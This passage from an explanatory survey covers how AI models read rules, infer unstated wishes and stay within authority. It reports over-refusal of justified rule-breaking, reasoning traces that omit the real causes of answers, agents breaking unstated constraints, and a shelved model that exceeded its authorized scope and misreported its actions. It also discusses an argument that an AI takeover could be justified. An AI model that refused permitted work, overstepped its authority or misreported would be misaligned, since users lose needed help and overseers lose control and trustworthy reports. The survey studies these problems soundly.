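The answer also depends on which question is asked. Nunes and colleagues asked whether a character broke the rule, not whether the restaurant should turn him away. When they allowed only a yes or no, Claude 3 Opus answered that the rule was broken at least 89% of the time in cases that violated only its text, and at most 24% of the time in cases that defeated only its purpose. These answers need not reflect strict literalism, because someone can consistently think that Louis broke the rule and deserves a table.

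Answers varied more among people than among repeated answers from the same model. For a typical case, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 1.16 points among people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the first four models, though the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The gap remained even though Nunes and colleagues had adjusted the randomness of each model's answers to match the spread among people as closely as possible. If a city used one model to settle every dispute about its parks, the decisions would be more predictable than those of many keepers, but a reading that a sizeable minority of residents favour might never prevail.

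People give more weight to a rule's text and less to its purpose when they must wait 15 seconds before answering than when they must answer within four seconds, perhaps because the delay lets them suppress an immediate moral reaction. Telling a model that it has four seconds doesn't change how long it computes, so Nunes and colleagues expected the remark not to affect a competent model's answers. It didn't affect those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, which could be a sign of memorization.

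Nunes and colleagues then varied how much five recent models actually reasoned before answering. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 gave about an eighth less weight to the text, and an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, found fewer breaches. Both moved away from the text, whereas people move towards it. In a small sample of their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed the rule's text and seldom mentioned its purpose, even in cases like Paula's. Their answers clearly depended on the purpose, so the written reasoning left out part of what produced them.

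### When people may break a rule

Suppose a man collapses beside the park's pond and an ambulance drives in with its siren on. The ambulance breaks the wording of the vehicle rule. If the rule exists to keep the park quiet and free of fast traffic, the ambulance defeats that purpose too. Nearly everyone would still let it in, so a machine that reads rules by their purpose also needs some way to tell when it's right to break a rule that applies.

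Contractualism is a family of views in moral philosophy according to which rules should be judged by whether the people they affect could agree to them. The cognitive scientist Sydney Levine and her colleagues have used this idea to explain how people judge exceptions to rules. They propose that people in effect consider whether everyone affected would accept the exception if they could stop and negotiate.

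For example, a customer who has queued for his soup might come straight back to the counter because he didn't get a spoon. Everyone in the queue loses a few seconds, but any of them might need a spoon another day, so they would probably agree to let him go first. They wouldn't agree for a man who just hates waiting, because they all hate waiting. The same reasoning covers the ambulance, since anyone in the park might be the next to collapse. This approach, unlike Hooker and Kim's generalization principle, depends on how much a plan burdens other people, so a machine using it has to work out who those people are and what they would accept.

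Jin, Levine and colleagues tested language models on such judgements in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022). Their dataset, MoralExceptQA, contains cases in which somebody breaks a familiar rule, such as the one against cutting in line, and the model has to predict whether people would find this acceptable. They got better predictions by first asking the model what the rule was for and who would gain or lose. The models they tested are now obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

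### Refusing to help people break bad rules

A model could judge exceptions well and still not act on its judgement. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested this with 1,290 invented requests for help in getting round a rule. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, schools, landlords and clubs. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the rest, there was a good reason not to obey it:

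- The authority had no right to make the rule.
- The rule was unjust, absurd or obsolete.
- The authority applied the rule unfairly, for instance by changing it retroactively.
- The rule was sound, but the person had a compelling reason to break it.

One user wants to get around a housing policy that discriminates by family status. Another is a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. An automated check removed any case where a reasonable person could have defended the rule.

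Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families. The models helped with 24.6% of requests to get round a defective rule or make a justified exception, and with 4.2% of the control requests. They therefore treated bad rules somewhat differently from good ones, but still declined about three-quarters of the first group. They helped most when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) and least when the rule was sound but an exception was justified (22.7%), which is the kind of case Levine's account is about.

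Caution about dangerous information explains part of this. Just over half of the requests needed knowledge that might be harmful in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. Pattison and colleagues excluded these requests and found that the models still declined 59.6% of the rest.

"Declining" here, however, includes any answer that leaves the user unable to do exactly what she asked, even a sympathetic and useful one. If a tenant asks how to get round a discriminatory policy and the model explains how to file a complaint, that counts as declining, though a complaint might serve her better. A model also has only the user's account, which justifies some caution, but the harm from believing a false account varies. If a homeowner has invented an absurd rule about the colour of her curtains, helping her evade it harms nobody.

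Pattison and colleagues also report that in more than half of the refusals, the model considered whether the rule deserved to be followed. They conclude that models can often reason about a rule's legitimacy, but that something else overrides this reasoning when they decide whether to help. This result is less certain than the refusal rate because another model classified the answers, and human reviewers found that it gave too much credit for such reasoning.

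Being more helpful in general wouldn't solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests that had a good reason behind them, the highest rate of any model, but it also helped with 33.5% of the control requests, which sought to evade fair rules. Pattison and colleagues overstate the case when they say that it doesn't distinguish just rules from unjust ones, since the gap between its two rates is 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average of 20.3. Still, a model that helps people evade fair rules a third of the time is a poor example to follow. Every version of GPT-5.4 helped with fewer than 11% of the justified requests, and letting it reason before answering made almost no difference.

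### One rule among many

Methods like deliberative alignment rely on a model that judges answers against written rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that how such a judge applies a rule depends on how many other rules it is given. In one case, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and an AI system replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no breach of any rule when it was given the full list.

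The list was a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec with 57 rules. Liao and colleagues tested six judges on 500 conversations. For each judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different breach rate when it read the whole list, and the judge was almost always more lenient. Many of the largest changes involved style rules, such as being concise. But judges also became more lenient on rules about acting within an agreed scope, trying to prevent imminent harm, and respecting the letter and spirit of instructions.

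A lenient verdict may be right. Lawyers hold that a text should be read as a whole, and Fuller would presumably have agreed. A long answer might seem to break a rule about being concise until the judge also reads the rule about being thorough. Liao and colleagues accept that there is no agreed set of right answers for the Model Spec. They worry that the judge decides which rules to set aside without being told to, and that it may set aside even rules the developer meant to be absolute.

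They also compared each judge's overall verdict with the verdict that its separate readings imply. If "yes, broken" counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, a consistent judge should satisfy:

verdict on the whole list = max(verdict on rule 1, …, verdict on rule 57)

Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the whole list. Judges' verdicts were inconsistent with this in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40 to 80% when it had all 57.

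Part of this increase may be arithmetic. Suppose a judge reading rules one at a time wrongly reports a breach 2% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will report at least one false breach in about 4% of conversations when there are two rules, and in about 68% when there are 57 (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). A judge that read the whole list and correctly found nothing wrong would then seem inconsistent. This can't explain the leniency on individual rules, though, because for that result Liao and colleagues compared each rule with itself.

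None of the remedies Liao and colleagues tried worked fully. Making the judge go through the list rule by rule made three judges more consistent but two others less so. Training one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to agree with its own separate readings cut its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. They also had a program rewrite the list to make it less ambiguous. The two best versions both added some exemptions and rules about which rules take priority. These versions made the judge consistent in about a fifth of the conversations where it hadn't been, and inconsistent in another 4%. Rewriting seems more useful than training because people can read the new priorities and object to them, whereas priorities learned in training stay hidden in the judge.

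### How much freedom to interpret

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that designers have three options for handling a machine's moral rules, and that each fails. They can fix what the rules mean, leave the machine free to interpret them, or have it learn interpretations from human behaviour.

A rule with a fixed meaning will eventually require something terrible. For example, a robot that may never be the first to use force can't drag someone off an unsafe bridge. Arvan thinks adding exceptions doesn't help, because people disagree about what the exceptions are, and much of what they value, such as kindness and friendship, is hard to codify.

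A machine that is free to interpret its rules can arrive at a reading that its designers would abhor. Arvan's example is the film *I, Robot*, in which the central computer must not allow humans to come to harm. It takes this as a duty to protect humanity as a whole, and tries to enslave people for their own good. The designers could rule out that reading in advance, but then they would be fixing the rule's meaning again. Arvan argues that even a temporary takeover might be right if nothing else could prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone.

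A machine that learns from people's behaviour will learn their vices too, and nobody can predict how it will act on them. Arvan cites a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and genocidal language from users in less than a day.

The argument's main weakness is that it treats freedom of interpretation as a single setting for the whole machine. Most applications of most rules fall in Hart's core of clear cases, where people who disagree bitterly about ethics still agree that a car is a vehicle. Designers can fix the meaning of a few rules and leave the rest open, as Anthropic does with its hard constraints. The drawback is that in Arvan's nuclear war example, a machine with a fixed rule against seizing power would let the war happen. But a machine that is allowed to seize power whenever it is convinced a war is coming seems far more dangerous, as the false alarm that Petrov faced suggests.

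Fixed meanings also have a flaw that Arvan associates mainly with flexible ones. LaCroix and Bengio point out in *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) that a system that maximizes something within explicit limits tends to end up exactly at those limits. Such a system chooses x to make a reward R(x) as large as possible while keeping g(x) ≤ 0. If R and g are linear and the problem has a best solution, there is always one at a corner of the permitted region. This doesn't hold for every problem, but in any particular case, a limit is holding the system back if removing it would let the system get a higher reward.

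Suppose the park admits delivery robots at up to 10 kilometres an hour and a company rewards its robot for speed. The robot will drive at 10 kilometres an hour past a group of toddlers without having reinterpreted the rule. The limit isn't a good enough substitute for "drive safely", and the reward leads the robot to drive at the limit even where that is unsafe.

LaCroix and Bengio conclude that complex standards such as moral ones are better left implicit, in a trained network or in broad principles that people apply case by case. But a system can also exploit a trained judge model. If the judge misses certain breaches when it checks 57 rules at once, training on its verdicts will reward those breaches.

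The evidence on learned interpretation is better than Arvan feared. Nunes and colleagues used sixteen cases about dogs, shoes, vehicles and wild animals to test models that had learned mostly from human writing. The models applied everyday rules much as people do, not in an exaggerated or vicious way. But close average agreement on sixteen cases can't rule out the rare disasters that worry Arvan. He raised this concern about GenEth, a later program by Michael and Susan Anderson that agreed with five ethicists on 88% of answers to 24 test questions. He argues that even 99% agreement would be unacceptable if the remaining 1% included enslaving humanity.

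His claim that designers can't find the right amount of freedom also has some support. In the tests by Pattison and colleagues, models helped with anywhere from 7.7% to 58.0% of justified requests, though presumably every developer was trying to refuse harmful requests and help with reasonable ones. The judges that Liao and colleagues tested became more lenient simply because the list got longer. A developer may know roughly how strict it wants a model to be and still not get that result. Training a model on the reasons for its rules is one attempt to deal with this.

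Arvan's own solution is to give machines the ability and motive to engage in what psychologists call mental time-travel, which means imagining possible pasts and futures, including from other people's perspectives. Such a machine would try to keep its interpretations within the range the moral community has publicly negotiated, and would adjust as people renegotiated that range. This resembles the imagined bargaining in Levine's account, but the range a community has actually negotiated may be as unjust as any other norm it enforces.

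Real negotiation would be a useful check on imagined negotiation, but it takes time. A machine at the park gate could ask the keeper about Fuller's truck, because the memorial can wait until tomorrow. It wouldn't have time to ask about the ambulance, so somebody has to decide beforehand which emergencies the machine may treat as exceptions.

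## Working out what a person wants from an incomplete request

People word requests much less carefully than a park authority words rules that strangers will read for years, because they expect the listener to fill in what they leave out. The British philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners do this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975).

Grice treated conversation as cooperative. People expect a speaker to say as much as the occasion needs and no more, to be truthful, to keep to the point and to be clear. These expectations let a listener work out what the speaker hasn't said. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be beside the point if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so the driver concludes that he can probably buy petrol there. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way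 an implicature.

Listeners also consider what else the speaker could have said. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "some of the apples are red". Most people take this to mean that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all". The speaker can cancel the inference by adding "in fact, they all are", which would be a contradiction if "not all" were part of the literal meaning.

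When a person leaves something out of a request, they may not want it, or they may want it so obviously that they see no need to mention it. If the student who wants more disk space says "delete some of the films", her choice of "some" rather than "all" suggests that a few should stay. She doesn't ask to keep her thesis because that is too obvious to mention. To interpret both omissions correctly, a machine needs information about what people in her position normally want.

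### Combining words with conduct

The rule that let a newcomer infer a norm from her neighbours' conduct can also express Grice's reasoning, with a goal in place of the norm:

P(goal | words, conduct) ∝ P(goal) × P(words, conduct | goal)

The prior, P(goal), is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and the last term is how likely someone with that goal would be to speak and act as this person did.

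Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant on this principle and called it CLIPS. In one of their cases, a person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" without saying how many. With some invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

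| Possible goal | Prior | Chance of putting out three plates | Chance of asking for forks and knives | Using conduct only | Using words only | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner for three | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 31% | 33% | 79% |
| Dinner for four | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7% | 66% | 18% |
| Sandwiches for three | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 62% | 1% | 3% |

The plates alone favour sandwiches, and the request alone favours dinner for four. Together they favour dinner for three, so the assistant should fetch three of each.

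To calculate these likelihoods, CLIPS assumes that the person has worked out a plan for herself and CLIPS, follows her own part of it, and mentions only a few important steps, since long instructions take effort. For each possible goal, a planning program works out what the two would do, and a language model estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to say what she said.

The assistant must not treat its own behavior as evidence of what a person wants. If it has stood still so far and counts this as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that she wants something she can get without help, and it will keep standing still.

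Finally, CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that are still possible. In one puzzle, the person asks CLIPS to open a red door, but there are two. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so CLIPS opens that one without having to know which gem she wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with doors, keys and gems, and on 25 household tasks. In the puzzles, it gave the person's true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only her words and 0.31 when it used only her actions. A hundred people who judged the same kind of puzzles averaged 0.67. Nobody could have averaged 1, because some puzzles fit several goals equally well. Assistants that took the instruction literally often gave the wrong help. In one case, the person asked for a single red key but needed two to reach her gem, and CLIPS fetched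 both.

GPT-4V, a 2023 model, scored only 0.29, but that comparison is out of date and was never quite fair, because CLIPS had the rules of each world in a form its planner could use and a complete list of possible goals (four gems in the puzzles and between 6 and 12 tasks in the household). An assistant working on somebody's computer has no such list, and a goal missing from the list can't gain any probability, whatever the person says.

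### Treating a stated objective as evidence

An objective written into a program can be as incomplete as any other request. In the main example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a mobile robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She has lawns and paths in mind, so her reward doesn't penalize the lava that the robot later comes across.

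Inverse reward design treats the reward that Alice wrote as evidence about the one she wanted. It assumes that she chose a reward that would work well on the ground she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward, ground she pictured) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward the robot would earn on that ground by following the stated reward, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Because the ground she pictured contained no lava, V is the same whether she would regard lava as terrible, harmless or wonderful. The robot should therefore stay uncertain about lava, even if her program happens to assign it a number.

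Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it can reach the target in four steps by crossing one square of lava, or in eight steps by going around. Each step subtracts 1 from its reward, and the true value of the lava square is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10.

| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
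| Round it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes its average reward across its guesses about what the person wants walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward, which goes around the lava.

In their simulations, this robot avoided lava much better than one that followed the stated reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava sensor and had to work from raw readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and targets labelled each square first. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. For the other robot, the labels made it harder to find the rewards that would explain the behaviour Alice's reward produced.

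The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would even avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect that robots will need to ask the designer questions.

The student's request to "delete old documents to free up space" is incomplete in the same way as Alice's reward. A file's age is a good guide to whether she still needs it for the files she has in mind, such as expired invoices and last year's timetables. But her request is weak evidence of what she wants done with the scans of her grandfather's letters, which are also old. A machine that always planned for the worst case would free no space, because it would never delete anything.

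### When a question is worth its cost

The request comes from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, who take it to exclude active projects and files without a backup. Suppose that deleting a file the student wanted would cost her 100, and that answering a question would cost her 1. If p is the chance that deleting a particular file is a mistake, going ahead has an expected cost of 100p. This is more than 1 once p is above 1%, so that is when the machine should ask. In general, it should ask when:

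p > cost of a question / cost of a mistake

| Situation | Cost of a mistake | Cost of a question | Ask when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary file | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| A file she can restore from the recycle bin | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| An ordinary file, but she is sitting an online exam | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| The only copy of her thesis | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% |

Moving files to the recycle bin instead of erasing them raises the threshold from 1% to 20%, which may help more than guessing better what she wants. But it frees no space until she empties the bin, so the machine may only be delaying the decision about whether to erase them.

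Applying the rule to one file at a time can go badly wrong. Suppose each of 200 old files has a 0.5% chance of being one she wants. Each chance is below the threshold, so the machine would delete all the files without asking. But the chance of deleting at least one file she wants is 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), and the expected loss is 100. Showing her the whole list once would be well worth the trouble.

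She might approve a list of 200 files without reading it. If she would notice only half of the mistakes, a question about an ordinary file saves 50p instead of 100p, and the threshold for asking doubles to 2%. It is often better for the machine to check first whether a file has a backup or whether she opened it last week, which requires nothing from her and leaves a much shorter list to ask about.

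### Testing for unstated requirements

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested whether models check the situation before they act. They wrote 205 scenarios based on iPhone functions, with a language model simulating the phone from a script. In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The model being tested also has to switch the sound to mono so that neither listener misses anything, centre the left-right balance, and make sure the podcast is still playing afterwards. It passes only if it meets every condition.

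The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, though on average it met 72.7% of the conditions in each. In some of the partly failed runs that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined, models acted on what they could see at the start without checking the calendar or the current settings. More reasoning before acting raised scores by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The pass rate doesn't measure how often assistants fail on ordinary requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model did badly on it and at least one other got everything right. This helps the test distinguish between models, but it excludes the requests that every model handled well. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI and so benefits from showing that models have such weaknesses. Most of the models tested are from 2025 or earlier,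 and newer ones have since replaced the strongest of them.

The "right" answers are also debatable. An author and two reviewers had to agree on each scenario, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that the requirements may not reflect what all kinds of users expect. In the AirPods scenario, for instance, the balance starts well to the right. The owner may have set it that way because he hears badly in one ear, and he might not want an assistant to change it.

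Models in that test could not ask the user anything, but *π-BENCH* (2026) allows questions. It has 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each task starts with a short request and comes with a list of hidden intents, such as a file format the user settled on in an earlier session. The assistant can satisfy an intent unprompted, ask about it, or leave the user to bring it up. The proactivity score is the share of intents that the assistant satisfies unprompted or asks about. A separate completeness score measures how much of the required work the assistant gets right by the end.

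Across nine models, proactivity ranged from 43.1% to 67.0% and completeness from 52.1% to 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness but only 43.1% for proactivity, so it did reasonable work once the user had spelled everything out. In legal handovers, the models averaged 84.1% for completeness and 38.1% for proactivity. They could draft the document but often left the user to raise missing materials and follow-up actions.

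Earlier sessions helped the models. When the researchers removed them from groups of related tasks, the proactivity of three models on the last task fell by an average of 9.5 points, while completeness fell by 2.5. In Bayesian terms, the earlier sessions had given the models a better prior. Completeness fell little because the simulated user eventually supplied whatever the assistant had missed. A real user might have given up or not noticed that anything was missing. GPT-5.4 played the users and also graded much of the work, so these results depend partly on one model's representation of how people behave.

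### The limits of authority

A request seldom says what the machine may do to carry it out. Suppose the student shares her disk with a flatmate. Deleting his films would free a lot of space, and she might be delighted, but she has no right to allow it. Working out what she wants doesn't show whether the machine has permission, so the machine shouldn't treat deleting his films as just another risk to weigh against the inconvenience of asking her a question.

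In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when a request doesn't make such limits clear. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or reporting on access logs. One version of each task stated the goal, context and constraints in full, and six others each blurred or left out one of the three. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and carries out its actions), for a total of 20,160 runs.

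| What the agent was told | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal blurred | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal left out | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context blurred | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context left out | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints blurred | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints left out | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

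Averaged over the last two rows, unclear constraints lowered completion by 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. This is worrying because the user gets finished work and may never find out how the agent produced it. When the goal is unclear, she can usually see that the job isn't done.

However, the fall of 73 points makes the agents' judgement look worse than it was, because Huang and colleagues held every run to the full set of constraints, including those that nobody had told the agent about. An agent could perhaps guess that it shouldn't use somebody's login details, but it can't be expected to guess an arbitrary ban on a tool it has been given. Compliance still fell by 52 points when the constraints were blurred, which is a fairer test because the agents had some indication that a limit existed.

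The agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what full answers would have achieved. When the goal was missing, completion would have risen by about 24 points. When the constraints were blurred or missing, compliance would have risen by less than 5 points, because agents rarely asked about them. They tended to ask when they didn't know what to produce. Under the cost rule, they should instead give priority to asking what they're allowed to do, since an agent that has no idea what to produce is unlikely to do much damage.

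Problems with authority also led OpenAI, in September 2026, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. Without details of those evaluations, outsiders can't judge how large the problem was, or whether the model misjudged its limits or disregarded them.

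The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway. One of its justifications was that nobody had explicitly forbidden the action. In some tests, it continued even after being told that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. OpenAI's standard safeguards were not in use during these tests, and the model may have suspected that the exercise wasn't real. A better ability to infer unstated limits would not have prevented these breaches, because the model had already recognized the limits and didn't follow them.

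### Reading in wishes nobody has

Making a model more cautious about exceeding its authority can make it less useful. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the shelved model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it overcome obstacles.

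An agent that goes ahead too readily may also do things that nobody wanted. Asked to delete old documents, it might also reorganize the student's folders, assuming that someone who wants space probably wants order. Suppose 5% of people who make this request do want that, and the machine detects the wish in 80% of them but also wrongly infers it in 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 requests, it will reorganize folders for 40 people who wanted this and 95 who didn't. Even a fairly accurate machine will usually be wrong when it infers a wish that few people have.

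Neither *Implicit Intelligence* nor *π-BENCH* is well suited to detecting this error. Every scenario in the first contains an unstated requirement, and every task in the second comes with hidden intents, so a machine that always assumes there are unstated wishes will always be right that they exist. The proactivity score counts the real intents an assistant dealt with and deducts nothing for imaginary ones. A better test would penalize unwanted additions and include many requests with no unstated requirements, much as *Blind Refusal* included fair rules alongside bad ones.

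*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that estimates how much a question leaves unsaid. In its simulated town, a user who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. The system scores the gap between the literal question and the likely need from 0 to 1, and a higher score lets it look up more facts before answering. On 100 questions written to contain an unstated need, it covered that need slightly better than a standard agent did. But the scores were inversely calibrated, with a correlation of −0.33, so they didn't show how useful it would be to look further. A machine with estimates like these couldn't apply the 1% rule, because they wouldn't show when its risk of error had passed 1%.

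The Lin Wei example also shows that a wrong guess about what the user wants may harm someone else. The system can look up Lin Wei's mood and unspoken goals, among other facts. If the user only wanted to return an umbrella, looking these up needlessly invades her privacy.

Grice's point that a speaker can cancel an inference suggests one safeguard, which is to let a person's explicit words override the usual assumptions about what people want. If the student says "delete everything from before 2020, including the drafts, because I have copies", she has cancelled the assumption that she wants to keep her drafts. A machine that keeps them anyway is following most people's wishes instead of hers. The machine could still warn her if it finds that a copy is missing.

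The machine can offer to do work beyond the request instead of doing it unasked. An offer such as "Would you like me to sort the folders too?" takes a moment to read and does little harm if the guess is wrong. But offers take up attention just as questions do, and if an assistant adds five to every answer, people will soon stop reading them and miss the one that matters.

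## When a machine can be said to have a purpose

An assistant that offers to sort the student's folders has guessed at her purpose, but it could guess correctly without having a purpose of its own, just as a lift can take people to the right floor without having one. Most accounts of when a machine has a purpose draw on philosophers' work on what it takes for a person to do something on purpose.

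### Having a reason and acting on it

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguishes intentional actions from other things people do by whether a particular kind of "Why?" question applies to them, one that asks for the person's reason for acting. O'Brien quotes her answer in *Actions and questions*.

Suppose a porter is hurrying along a hospital corridor with a bag of blood. If someone asks why, he can give the reason that a surgeon needs it. Anscombe's question "Why?" asks for a reason of this kind. It doesn't apply if he sneezes on the way, because pollen explains the sneeze but isn't his reason for sneezing. It also doesn't apply to a trail of drips he is leaving without noticing.

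The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three forms of intention. A porter taking blood to a surgeon may have all three. The first is an intention for the future, such as having lunch at noon. The second is acting intentionally, as he does in walking. The third is the intention with which he acts, which is to get the blood to the surgeon. This third form is the closest to what a machine's own purpose would be.

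A language model will answer almost any "Why?", so an answer is weak evidence that it had a purpose. Models can also reject the question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models typically said, correctly, that they hadn't meant to say a word that someone else had inserted into their answer. But these self-reports still need checking against what happened inside the model.

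A person can also have one reason for doing something but do it for another. Say the porter takes a longer route that passes the pharmacy, where he has a prescription to collect, and the ward where his friend works. He has two reasons to go that way but may be going only for the prescription. In 1963, the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* summarizes his account of a reason as a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, combined with a belief that this action is of that kind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought only causation could explain why just one of a person's many reasons is the reason he acted.

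Many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with overturning that consensus. Richter explains in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)* that Anscombe, by contrast, regarded an intention as an aspect of the act, not an earlier event that causes it. Davidson's view suits people who test machines, because they can change a possible cause and see whether the behaviour changes.

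Causation isn't quite enough, though, as Davidson himself showed with an example that Brewer discusses. An exhausted climber wants to be rid of the weight of her partner on the rope. She realizes that letting go would achieve this, which unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her desire and belief caused her to drop him, but she didn't drop him for that reason. Similarly, if planning an urgent delivery overheated a robot's processor, and the robot then rolled out of control down a ramp to the right ward, its goal would have caused its arrival, but it wouldn't have gone there in order to make the delivery.

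### Calculating what an agent intended

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intended to affect an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

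Consider a hospital delivery robot with two routes. Route A delivers on time with probability 0.9 but blocks a door. Route B delivers with probability 0.6 and blocks nothing. A delivery is worth 10 and blocking the door costs 1. To test an outcome, give route B the same result on that outcome as route A and see which route the robot would then prefer:

| Situation | Route A | Route B | Robot takes |
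|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | A |
| B delivers whenever A would | 8 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | B |
| B blocks the door too | 8 | 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 | A |

If A had no delivery advantage, the robot would switch to B, so it took A in order to deliver. If both routes blocked the door, it would still take A, so blocking the door was a side effect. If neither route blocked the door, A would score 9 and B would score 6, so the robot would still take A, which supports the same conclusion.

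In symbols, slightly simplified, an agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes O if:

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O as *a* would leave it)

EU is expected utility, and the maximum is over the alternative actions a′ in a chosen "reference set". No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the same condition. Without this rule, delivery and blocking together would count as intended, because the robot would also switch to B if both outcomes were the same on either route. B would then score 8, and a tie is enough.

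Testing sets of outcomes also works for agents that have several reasons to act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man plants a bomb at a table where two people will have lunch, and he gains equally from each death. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so testing each death separately would suggest that he intended neither. He would hold off only if both were going to die anyway, so the smallest set that passes the test contains both deaths.

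The same calculation can distinguish a means from a side effect. Suppose A is more reliable only because blocking the door keeps a crowd out of a corridor that both routes use. If the door were blocked whichever route the robot took, B would match A's 0.9 probability of delivery and its score of 8. The robot would then have no reason to prefer A, so it intended to block the door as a means of delivering.

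Calling the blocked door a side effect doesn't excuse the robot. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, where someone wants a result, from indirect intent, which also covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but few people would think that matters. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately from intent, partly by how much the action raised the chance of the bad outcome. By that measure, the robot may deserve blame for blocking the door even though it didn't intend to.

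### Where the definitions can go wrong

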